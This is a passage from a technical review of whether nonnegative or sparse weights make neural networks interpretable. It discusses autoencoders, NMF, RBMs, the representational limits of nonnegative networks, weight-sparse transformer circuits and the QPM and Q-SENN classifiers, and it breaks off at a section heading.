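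Fine-tuning removed most of the differences. On MNIST, the final gap between the penalised network and the sparse autoencoder was 62 errors in 10,000 images. On NORB, a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore deliberately damaged inputs, finished slightly ahead with 88.11% accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The penalised network needed only 97 iterations of fine-tuning on MNIST, while the sparse autoencoder needed 400.

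Ayinde and Zurada later repeated the MNIST test with a slightly smaller first layer and got much better results from the sparse autoencoder. It scored 73.5% before fine-tuning and 97.7% after, against 84.7% and 97.4% for their combined penalty. The penalty's advantage before fine-tuning fell from 32 points to 11, and the ranking after fine-tuning reversed. The two studies suggest that penalising negative weights improves a classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning but makes little difference to its final accuracy.

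Fine-tuning also weakens the constraint. At this stage, the main method of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues applies the penalty only to the classifier's weights, so weights in earlier layers can become negative again. In one of their networks, 5.76% of the first-layer weights became negative.

### Following one digit through a network

Ayinde and Zurada made the most direct attempt to explain an output. They trained a deliberately small network, with two hidden layers of ten units and three output units, on the digits 1, 2 and 6, and followed an image of a 2 through it.

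In the first hidden layer, units 4 and 7 responded most strongly, with activations of 0.12 and 0.13. The picture of each unit's weights shows a distinct part of the digit. In the second layer, the most active units were 2, 6, 8 and 10, with activations of 0.091, 0.069, 0.061 and 0.061. Ayinde and Zurada attribute this to these units' strong connections to units 4 and 7 in the first layer. The output unit for "2" has its strongest connections to the same four second-layer units, and its activation was 99.62%.

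Positive weights make this kind of account possible because each strong connection along the path raises the total at the next unit. With mixed signs, a strongly active unit might be evidence against the answer. But the account depends on small differences in activation. Training aims for an average activation of 0.05 in every hidden unit, and two of the four "dominant" second-layer units were barely above that target. Ayinde and Zurada also did not switch off units 4 and 7 to see whether the network still recognised the 2.

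Ayinde and Zurada also used this approach to explain mistakes by a network that sorted NORB toys into animals, human figures and airplanes. It misclassified two animals as airplanes, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.60. They say one reason is that the hidden units had not learned features typical of these animals. This explanation would be useful because it suggests a gap in the features rather than a faulty classifier. But they reached it after seeing the mistakes and didn't use it to predict new ones.

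Their third example is a network with two hidden layers, of ten and five units, trained on the Reuters stories. They list the ten words with the largest weights into each first-layer unit, then follow the connections to the categories. They trace both *earn* (company earnings) and *acq* (acquisitions) mainly to the first, third and fourth word lists. But a few lines later, they call the third list the least relevant of all because it connects only to a second-layer unit with weak output weights. Their explanation contradicts itself, even though the network has mostly positive weights and only fifteen hidden units.

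### Judging the features

The evidence that these features are parts is mostly the designers' own interpretation of pictures. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues first describe their MNIST features as more localised than those of Lemme's autoencoder and NMF, but a few sentences later they call the features of those two methods more local than their own and therefore harder to recognise as strokes. On the ORL faces, they report that most of their features combine several facial parts, such as an eye, a nose and a mouth. The parts became smaller as they raised α from 0.003 to 0.3.

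Ponchon and colleagues compared four methods, including their own, with 100 features each. They found the features from Lemme's autoencoder too local and those from the autoencoder with the quadratic penalty too global. They got clean, highly interpretable parts from Hoyer's version of NMF, which constrains the sparseness of the scores. Their own autoencoder, which had a strictly nonnegative decoder, gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four, but its features showed nearly complete shapes. When they made its activations sparser, the features became even less local, much as Hoyer had found with NMF on faces.

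They also used a test that doesn't rely on anyone's eye. Dilation is an operation that thickens the shapes in an image. If features hardly overlap, one can thicken each feature separately, add the results and get nearly the same image as by thickening the original. If they overlap a lot, the sum is too bright. The table gives the squared error per pixel:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
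| NMF with sparse scores | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Lemme's autoencoder | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Ponchon's autoencoder | 0.069 | 0.066 |
| Autoencoder with the quadratic penalty | 0.18 | 0.030 |

The autoencoder with the quadratic penalty did far worse than the others on digits but came second on clothing. NMF's lower error shows that it separated the images into distinct pieces better than any of the three autoencoders. But a low error doesn't guarantee readability, because features that don't overlap can still be meaningless.

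For text, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues printed the twenty words with the largest weights for seven of their network's fifteen hidden units. The words had their endings removed. The *grain* list is easy to recognise, with *wheat*, *crop*, *corn* and *maiz* near the top. The *acq* list includes *acquir*, *merger* and *asset*, but its fourth word is *barrel*, and *barlei* (barley) appears further down. Takeovers of oil companies might explain *barrel*, but barley is harder to explain. The list for *money-fx*, the foreign exchange category, includes *rice*, and *barrel* also appears under *trade*.

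The choice of vocabulary made coherent lists more likely. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues limited the network's input to 200 words, selected partly by how much each reveals about a story's category. A unit that grouped these words at random would still produce a list of words typical of some topic. The researchers printed no lists from the sparse autoencoder, so a reader can't tell how much the penalty improved the lists. Ayinde and Zurada did print lists from a network with weights of both signs beside those from their nonnegative network. They judged the nonnegative network much easier to follow, but that was again the designers' opinion.

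### Sounds one can listen to

Recent work on sound offers a better way to check what a component represents, because people can listen to the component. The input is a spectrogram, a table of nonnegative numbers that show how strong each frequency is at each moment. A nonnegative autoencoder with one hidden layer represents a recording as a set of spectra, stored in the decoder's weights, and activations that show when and how loudly each spectrum sounds.

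In *A Neural Network Alternative to Non-Negative Audio Models*, Smaragdis and Venkataramani (2016) first kept only the activations and outputs nonnegative and let the weights take either sign. The network reproduced a short piano passage with four different pitches well, but some of its spectra had negative values and cancelled each other, which obscured the individual notes. When they added a sparsity penalty on the activations, the network found features equivalent to those of nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF).

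Burred and Cella decided against this approach because it can't guarantee nonnegative weights, and because sparse activations don't suit sounds that overlap in time. They clip all the weights once at the start, when about half the random values would otherwise be negative, and again after every training step. Their networks have no biases, so no constant can offset the positive contributions.

The demonstration uses a mixture of three sounds: three trumpet notes at one pitch, two at a lower pitch and three bursts of white noise. The decoder has an inner layer of three units and an outer layer of nine. The three inner activations follow the loudness of the three sounds. The inner unit for the noise connects to only one outer unit, whose spectrum is the only one that contains broadband noise. The weights show that both trumpet sounds use spectrum 8, which consists of a single frequency. Some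 of the other spectra are near-duplicates.

A user can also test the explanation by silencing two of the inner units and listening to what remains. If the remaining unit represents the noise bursts, no trumpet should be audible. The user can create a new sound by connecting the timing of the noise bursts to a trumpet spectrum. Composers can therefore use the network as an editing tool, provided they can roughly predict what a change will do.

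With clipping alone, networks with three or more decoder layers produced components that were too redundant, so Burred and Cella had to add a sparsity penalty on the outermost weights of the encoder and decoder. This produced more varied spectra, though one of the spectra for the low trumpet note lacked the note's fundamental frequency. They also report that networks with more layers are harder to configure and train.

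Each network learns from a single recording and is never used on another, so overfitting is an advantage. A network used on unfamiliar sounds might not divide them so neatly. The components from each decomposition add up exactly to the original recording, so listeners could judge whether each one is a recognisable sound, but Burred and Cella did not run a listening test.

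## What nonnegative weights stop a network from computing

An autoencoder can largely rebuild its input by adding parts together, but a classifier also has to count some inputs against an answer. For example, a lit pixel on the left side of a digit is evidence against a 3, because it may belong to an 8, but a network with only nonnegative weights can't lower its score for "3" in response.

### Outputs that never fall

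Take two inputs x and y, and suppose that no number in x is larger than the corresponding number in y. If a hidden unit has nonnegative weights, its total for y minus its total for x is

$$\sum_n w_n\,(y_n - x_n)\;\ge\;0$$

because no term in the sum is negative. The bias drops out, so it can have either sign. The sigmoid and the rectified linear function (ReLU) never decrease, so the unit's activation is at least as high for y as for x. The same argument then covers the next layer, which takes these activations as its inputs, and every layer after that. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove this for networks of any depth. Their proof also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image.

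The simplest function that nonnegative weights rule out is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Turning on the first input must raise the output from 0 to 1, and turning on the second must lower it back to 0. If the output never falls when an input is turned on, its value for (1, 1) is at least its value for (1, 0), so it misses one of those two targets by at least 0.5, however many units the network has. Wang and colleagues give the example of a deer that must avoid leaves that are green and straight or red and curved, but can eat leaves that are green and curved or red and straight, so it needs to know both colour and shape to decide whether to eat a leaf.

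Many simpler tasks are also impossible for a single output. The edge detector's output in the four-pixel example has to fall when the right pair of pixels gets brighter. An output that responds only to medium brightness would have to fall when the image got brighter than that. If an 8 lights every pixel that a certain 3 does, an output for "3" must be at least as high for the 8 as for the 3.

A single negative weight can let a network compute a function that nonnegative weights rule out. Wang and colleagues show a network with three hidden units that computes exclusive-or once they flip the sign of one output weight.

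### Comparing two scores

Most classifiers have one output per class and choose the class with the highest score, which lets them compute exclusive-or without negative weights. For example, a network can have two sigmoid hidden units, each with a weight of 20 on both inputs. The first has a bias of −10, so its activation is almost 1 if at least one input is on and almost 0 otherwise. The second has a bias of −30, so its activation is almost 1 if both inputs are on and almost 0 otherwise. The score for "different" is the first unit's activation, and the score for "same" is twice the second unit's activation, plus 0.5.

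| Inputs | Either | Both | Score for "different" | Score for "same" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Neither score ever falls as an input rises, but the difference between them can fall, and it has the right sign in all four cases. Wang and colleagues say their limits extend easily to problems with several classes. That seems true only if each output must pass its own threshold, because comparing the outputs avoids the limits.

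Jan Chorowski proved in 2012 that a three-layer network with nonnegative weights can shatter any given set of points, which means that for any labelling of the points, some choice of weights produces it. A general version of the two-score trick does this with only one hidden layer. Every hidden unit has the same positive weights, chosen so that no two points have the same weighted sum. The points are ordered by that sum, and wherever the label changes, a hidden unit switches on and stays on for all later points. Its connection to the newly correct class has a weight large enough to give that class the highest score. For exclusive-or, the sum is x₁ + x₂ and the label changes twice, which gives the units "either" and "both".

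Every hidden unit in this construction computes the same weighted sum of all the inputs, with a different bias, so none of the features picks out a distinct part of the input. A nonnegative network can therefore memorise any labels, but that is no reason to expect its features to be readable.

### What happens to the explanation

The network still subtracts, but between the class scores instead of inside the hidden units. This is an improvement in one respect, because the reader knows where the subtraction happens and has names for the two scores being compared. In an ordinary network, contributions can cancel inside any hidden unit, and most of those units have no names.

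However, a list of positive contributions can leave out the deciding evidence. Suppose a network correctly labels a 3. Every stroke of the 3 also fits an 8, so the strokes support both classes. The dark left side of the image distinguishes the two, but dark pixels contribute zero to every score. A list of what raised the score for "3" will therefore include only strokes that the 8 shares. Similarly, the inputs (1, 0) in the table count as "different" partly because the second input is off, which doesn't appear among the contributions to either score.

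The sign of a final-layer weight also means less than it seems to. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to all the weights from one hidden unit to the classes therefore doesn't change any prediction. Suppose a unit has a weight of −3 to the digit "3" and zero to the other nine digits. Adding 3 to all ten weights gives zero for "3" and 3 for each of the others. The unit now looks like evidence for nine digits instead of evidence against one, although the predictions are the same. Any signed final layer can be made nonnegative in this way, so the constraint limits what the network can compute only through the earlier layers.

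Another way to get around this limit is to change the inputs. If each pixel x comes with a second input, 1 − x, a dark pixel can contribute positively. A single nonnegative output can then compute exclusive-or by adding "first on and second off" to "first off and second on". Hoyer's separate channels for bright and dark places in natural scenes work similarly. Adding the second inputs doubles the number of inputs, but it lets the explanation of the 3 include the dark left side.

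### Convexity in networks with ReLU units

Nonnegative weights further restrict ReLU networks to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU, max(0, z), to one. As the inputs increase, each output can therefore rise at a steady or growing rate, but it can't level off once it starts rising.

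*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the square root as an example of an increasing function that no such network can approximate closely between 0 and 1. If the network is exact at 0 and 1, its value at x = ¼ can be at most ¼, but the square root there is ½. Even if the network is allowed errors at all three points, it must be off by at least ⅛ at one of them.

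The effect of one input also can't shrink as the others rise. Raising an input can turn ReLU units on but never off, and each unit that turns on can only increase the effect of its inputs. A ReLU output with nonnegative weights therefore can't even compute the OR of two inputs, because if each input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, both together must raise it to at least 2 instead of the 1 that OR requires. An output meant to detect a nose in any of several positions would count overlapping matches more than once.

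Comparing two scores also gets around this limit. For exclusive-or, replacing "either" with x₁ + x₂, and twice "both" with three times max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), gives the same differences as in the table. The bias of −1 is necessary. If the inputs, weights and biases are all nonnegative, no total is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the network computes only a weighted sum plus a constant.

Nonnegative biases also seriously restrict networks with sigmoids. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor, 2024) studies networks whose weights and biases are all nonnegative. Its results imply that an autoencoder of this kind with sigmoid outputs can reproduce at most one nonnegative input exactly, though it may still be able to reproduce many inputs approximately.

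Convexity can also make a network easier to read. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017) allows weights of both signs in the first layer and constrains only the later ones. If a network has one hidden layer and nonnegative output weights, the inputs that score below zero form a convex region, without holes or separate pieces. Such a network can still compute exclusive-or, because max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. With a second hidden layer and nonpositive weights in both later layers, the network can separate any two finite sets of examples that don't overlap. It also splits each class into clusters, each inside a convex region that excludes the other classes. An analyst could then study one cluster at a time, although the first-layer features may still span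 the whole input and involve heavy cancellation between positive and negative terms.

### Monotone networks that can level off

Some applications need outputs that never fall when an input increases. For example, increasing a house's size should not lower its predicted price. Researchers have found ways to build such monotone networks without limiting them to convex functions.

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted inputs add up to at least a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of these units with nonnegative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function. Two layers are too few. Suppose the output should be 0 for the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 for (1, 1). If a hidden unit is on for (1, 1), its two weights add up to at least its threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least as much, so the unit is also on for (2, 0) or (0, 2).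 The outputs for those two points must therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't both be 0. With a third layer, the network can first check whether each input is at least 1 and then require both.

Requiring nonnegative weights can greatly increase the number of units a network needs, even when the function is monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function for which the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the weights must be nonnegative, but only polynomially if they can have either sign. Even if every unit in the nonnegative network were easy to read, there could be too many to read.

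Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks can also approximate any monotone function with four layers. Their method alternates ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z), which rises to zero and then stays there. With this function, "either" is 1 + min(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). In their proof, the first three layers identify the training points whose target is at least a given value. The last layer adds up the differences between successive targets, none of which is negative.

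They also prove that ordinary ReLU is enough if all the weights are zero or negative. Two negative weights in a row have a positive effect, so the output of a network with an even number of layers still never falls when an input rises. For example, the hidden unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) detects "neither", and subtracting its activation from 1 gives "either". The network can now level off, but half its layers contain units that respond to the absence of features. Readers may find these units harder to name than units that respond to a stroke.

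The version that Sartor and colleagues recommend for training puts no constraint on the weights. Each layer computes

$$W^{+}\,s(x) + W^{-}\,s(-x) + b$$

where W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and s is ReLU or a similar function. As x rises, s(−x) falls or stays level, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns this into a rise. A reader who took a negative weight to mean "counts against" would get it backwards.

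This design did better than a plain nonnegative network of sigmoid units on five standard data sets. Its accuracy was slightly higher on criminal reoffending (69.5% against 69.3%) and loan defaults (65.4% against 65.2%), and clearly higher on heart disease (94% against 89%). It cut the squared error on car fuel economy from 10.31 to 7.34, and its error on blog comments was also slightly lower. These tasks require monotonicity for only some inputs, such as 2 of 13 for heart disease. With that guarantee, a user knows which way each of those inputs can move the prediction, but the hidden units don't gain any meaning from it.

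### What the constraint costs in accuracy

The theory doesn't predict how much accuracy a classifier loses on real data, because comparing class scores restores much of what nonnegative weights rule out. Chorowski and Zurada (2015) addressed this question by training constrained networks to classify MNIST digits and Reuters news stories, and compared the patterns these networks learned with those from an ordinary network, PCA and NMF. According to Piotrowski and colleagues, the constraint brought no significant loss of predictive power "in some scenarios", which leaves open the possibility of significant losses in others.

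Two applied studies found opposite effects of nonnegative weights on performance. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, the unconstrained network classified slightly better, with 99.64% correct on test data, and learned slightly faster. Some hidden units in the nonnegative network became permanently inactive. *Deep in the Bowel*, which predicts the levels of chemicals in the gut from the microbes living there, reports that clipping negative weights to zero improved both fit and sparsity. A constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, so the gain must come from easier training or better generalisation. The constrained model also can't represent a microbe that lowers a chemical's level by consuming it, unless the microbe counts are shares of a fixed total.

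Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) provide the most detailed comparison in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They used Chorowski and Zurada's nonnegativity and sparsity constraints together, so the results don't show the effect of either one alone. Their networks had two hidden layers, with eight and two ReLU units, and two outputs. Each network was trained to tell apart two clothing categories from Fashion-MNIST. They also tested logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of 6,000 test images that each model classified correctly.

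| Model | Ankle boots or bags | Coats or pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.7 | 83.9 |
| Constrained logistic regression | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| The same, with labels swapped | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary network | 99.9 | 86.8 |
| Constrained network | 99.9 | 86.7 |

The constraints barely reduce the network's accuracy but lower that of logistic regression by up to 22 percentage points. The number of outputs may matter more to this difference than the hidden layers. Swapping the labels changes the result of constrained logistic regression, which suggests that it has a single output, so lit pixels can count only towards one of the classes. With two outputs, nonnegative weights and a softmax, it could make the same predictions as ordinary logistic regression, at least without the sparsity constraint.

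Chu and colleagues' method of explanation supports this reading. All images that switch on the same ReLU units go through the same linear classifier. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives one weight per pixel for each class. In the constrained network, none of these weights is negative. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 on-off patterns, but very few occurred in training. For boots and bags, 78 occurred in the ordinary network and 3 in the constrained one. For coats and pullovers, the numbers were 23 and 18.

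A single pattern covered 7,874 of the 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers, and its linear classifier got 89.4% of those 7,874 right. That classifier would still score 88.0% on the full training set if it got all the other images wrong. Logistic regression, which is also linear, scored only 84.7% there, well short of the best linear classifier. The constrained network's advantage over logistic regression is therefore weak evidence for the value of hidden layers.

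Having fewer linear classifiers to read is a measurable gain, but Chu and colleagues judged by eye how readable each one was. For boots and bags, they found the ordinary network's pictures as easy to understand as those from logistic regression. For coats and pullovers, the ordinary pictures were cluttered, while the constrained ones highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. A pixel affects the decision through the difference between its weights in the two pictures, so a pixel that is equally bright in both has no effect.

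They use this comparison to explain the constrained network's mistakes. The network labelled one coat a pullover because its scattered mosaic pattern matched more pullover features than coat features. It labelled one pullover a coat because of its white collar and breast, and because its dark shoulders and sleeves did not match the most important pullover features. A reader needs the pictures for both classes to understand either error.

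## Whether the benefit comes from sign or from sparsity

Nonnegative networks that learn parts nearly always also have sparse weights. For example, the penalty that Lemme and colleagues put on negative weights changed both the sign and the sparsity of the weights. Separating their effects requires models that have one property without the other.

### Four combinations

The most informative case is a network with sparse weights of both signs. If its features are readable, nonnegative weights aren't necessary for readability. In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2017) trained such a network on handwritten digits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with sparse weights of both signs.

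Sparse image classifiers exist both with and without negative weights. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) connects each class to about five features through positive or negative weights, while *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses only positive weights.

| | Dense weights | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | PCA and the ordinary RBM on faces: whole-face patterns | Tubiana and Monasson's RBM: pen strokes; Gao and colleagues' language models: small circuits; Q-SENN |
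| **Nonnegative** | Hoyer's NMF with feature sparseness set to 0.2, and plain NMF on the ORL photographs: whole faces | NMF on the CBCL photographs and the nonnegative RBM: facial parts; QPM |

Both dense cells contain whole faces and both sparse cells contain parts, which suggests that sparsity matters more than sign. But the models in the table differ in many other ways. In the nonnegative row, Hoyer's runs on the CBCL faces come closest to varying only sparsity.

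A clean comparison would train all four versions on the same data with the same architecture, and match the share of non-zero weights within each column. The experimenter would have to impose that share, for example by keeping the 50 largest weights into each unit in one network and the 50 largest positive weights in the other. The networks should also perform equally well, because a network that has learned little may have simple features. If a nonnegative network needs more units to match the others' performance, as it may, the experimenter would have to compare whole trade-off curves. Whoever names the features shouldn't know which network they came from. None of the studies in the table meets all these conditions.

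### Pen strokes from signed weights

Tubiana and Monasson's RBM had 400 rectified linear hidden units. After training on MNIST, each feature had both positive and negative weights but covered only a small region of the image, and the features looked like elementary strokes. When the network generated a digit, about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active.

To track sparsity, they calculated for each hidden unit

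$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

which equals k if k weights have the same size and the rest are zero. Divided by the number of pixels and averaged over the units, this gives p, roughly the fraction of weights that are not negligible. During training p fell to about 0.1, or some 78 pixels per feature, while the remaining weights grew. Nothing in the training objective asked for sparse weights, so fitting the digits was enough to produce them. It isn't enough for every collection, since Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary RBM learned whole-face patterns from photographs.

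They then worked out which properties make features combine in this way, using an RBM with random weights. Each weight is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise positive or negative with equal probability. Such a network can behave in three ways. It can settle on a single stored pattern, it can have all its hidden units weakly active without forming any coherent pattern, or it can build each image from many strongly active features. They call the last of these the compositional phase and derive four conditions for it:

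- The weights must be sparse. The number of strongly active units grows as 1/p, so halving the density doubles the number of features in an image.
- The weights that remain must be large enough for the hidden units to determine each pixel almost without randomness, which physicists call a low effective temperature.
- The hidden units must be nonlinear, with thresholds high enough to silence units whose features are absent.
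- The biases of the visible units must keep a suitable share of pixels lit. If they are too strong or too weak, the network falls into one of the other two phases.

As a check, they trained more RBMs on MNIST with penalties that produced different values of p. The number of active units followed the predicted 1/p closely.

None of the four conditions concerns sign, and in the analysis negative weights help keep a unit inactive when its feature is absent. The lit pixels then contribute positive and negative amounts that average to zero, so a modest threshold is enough. With nonnegative weights, these contributions would add up and the threshold would have to be higher.

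Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, imposed sparsity directly. Their data were artificial protein sequences, for which they knew which positions interact. They penalised the weights by

$$\frac{\lambda_1^2}{2Nq}\sum_{\mu}\Big(\sum_{i,v}|w_{i\mu}(v)|\Big)^2$$

where μ runs over the hidden units, N is the number of positions in the sequence, and q is the number of symbols possible at each position. The pull on each weight towards zero is proportional to the summed size of all the weights into the same unit. Raising one weight therefore increases the pressure on the others, which is a real form of competition among inputs. For nonnegative weights, the penalty has the same form as the one that Slawski and Hein found hidden in some data. Here it acts on signed weights, so inputs can compete without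 any rule about sign.

With suitable sparsity and number of hidden units, these RBMs also entered the compositional phase. The weights of an RBM with linear hidden units have the same rotational ambiguity as the factors in V ≈ WH, but Tubiana and colleagues point out that nonlinear units generally remove it.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into short pieces called tokens. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other layers contain hidden units that process each token separately. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from 100% to its final level, usually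 over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

The study measured interpretability by circuit size on 20 simple tasks. Each task was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task to a fixed accuracy while every other node was frozen at its average activation. A node is a hidden unit or one of the channels through which layers read and write information. Each non-zero weight between two remaining nodes counts as one edge, and the score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks.

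Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Counting edges favours the sparse models somewhat, because every possible connection between two nodes counts in a dense model. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three English-language tasks. On the third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

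The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention layer copies its value to the place where the string has to close. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections across the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could list everything that affects them.

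Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes, which is a harder test than naming the circuit's parts. The model outputs one or two closing brackets depending on the average of an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

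According to a post by one of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's main attraction is that one can be sure the interactions between units are sparse. A penalty that leaves many weights slightly below zero doesn't guarantee this.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

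Sparser weights don't improve every aspect of readability either. When the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values, performance tended to hold up better in models with more non-zero weights. So in the sparser models, a reader is more likely to have to explain how strongly a node is active as well as when it is active. For more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

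### Tests of the sparse models in 2026

A small circuit can misrepresent the network it came from. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit that got more than 95% of these nonsensical cases right. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. In some circuits, removing the other nodes also changed what a node responded to.

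Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. The correct rule is to match the first name's gender, but choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works equally well on those sentences. Many searches returned a circuit that followed the wrong rule, although the full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori points out that these results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training, but the main evidence that sparse training helps is the size of the circuits found by such searches.

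In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid that search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. They count the rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on ten new samples.

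By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues had a reliable description. In two models by Drori with the same architecture and training text, the share was 1.5% in the dense model and still only 9.6% in the sparse one. Both models had signed weights, so the nonnegativity constraint can't explain the difference.

Sparse and dense networks may also solve the same task in different ways. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs, at five levels of sparsity from dense to 90% zeros. They then compared circuits from the dense models with those from models in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads (the units within an attention layer) overlapped a lot, but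 many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke these ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Findings from a readable sparse model therefore may not hold for a dense one.

Compact circuits may not require sparse weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Researchers train these autoencoders to break a model's activations into separate features.

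### Five positive features per class

Q-SENN and QPM offer something close to a comparison of sign at equal sparsity. Both start from an ordinary image network, select 50 of its features, connect each class to an average of five, and retrain the features with those connections fixed. Q-SENN gives each connection a weight of +α or −α, where α is one number for the whole layer, and QPM gives each a weight of 1. The earlier SLDD-Model is equally sparse but allows weights of any size and sign. Norrenbrock and colleagues report these results, in percent, for 200 bird species and for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

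| | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, birds | 84.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Contrastiveness, birds | 87.2 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Contrastiveness, ImageNet | 93.4 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| Structural grounding, birds | 29.2 | 23.4 | 47.9 |

Contrastiveness measures how cleanly a feature's activations separate into on and off. QPM scores highest on birds and lowest on ImageNet, so these results don't show a consistent benefit from positive weights. However, removing negative weights from the last layer barely reduced accuracy.

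Structural grounding measures whether species that people describe as similar also have similar weights in the model. QPM scores about twice as high as Q-SENN, but the measure favours positive weights. Suppose two species share four features and differ in one. If each has a different fifth feature, as in QPM, the similarity of their weights is 4/5. If a signed model uses the same fifth feature for both, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other, the similarity is (4 − 1)/5 = 3/5. The signed model scores lower even though it represents the difference more directly. QPM also chooses its features by a different method and gives every class exactly five, so sign isn't the only difference between the models.

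Positive and sparse connections don't guarantee features with a single meaning. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) looked for separate concepts within each QPM feature. For the images in which a feature fires, they recorded which units were active in earlier layers, reduced each record to one number, and grouped the numbers into clusters, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. They found an average of 2.58 concepts per feature for birds, 2.38 for cars and 4.93 for ImageNet.

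They also trained QPM on birds and cars together. Many features served classes of both kinds, although birds and cars share hardly any visual concepts apart from colour. Their method split these features into bird concepts and car concepts with complete accuracy, without using labels for which collection each image came from. Splitting features also improved predictions. On ImageNet, the model can return a list of possible classes that contains the right one 88% of the time, and the split made these lists 34% shorter.

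The explanation is that training rewards each feature for firing on images from any class it serves. With 50 features and five per class, each feature serves about 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and no single visual concept is likely to cover them all. The feature can fire for any of several concepts while all its outgoing weights are positive. QPM constrains only the last layer, so these results don't show what would happen in a network with nonnegative weights throughout. But a unit at any layer can respond to two unrelated groups of inputs even under a nonnegativity constraint.

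### What a negative weight can state

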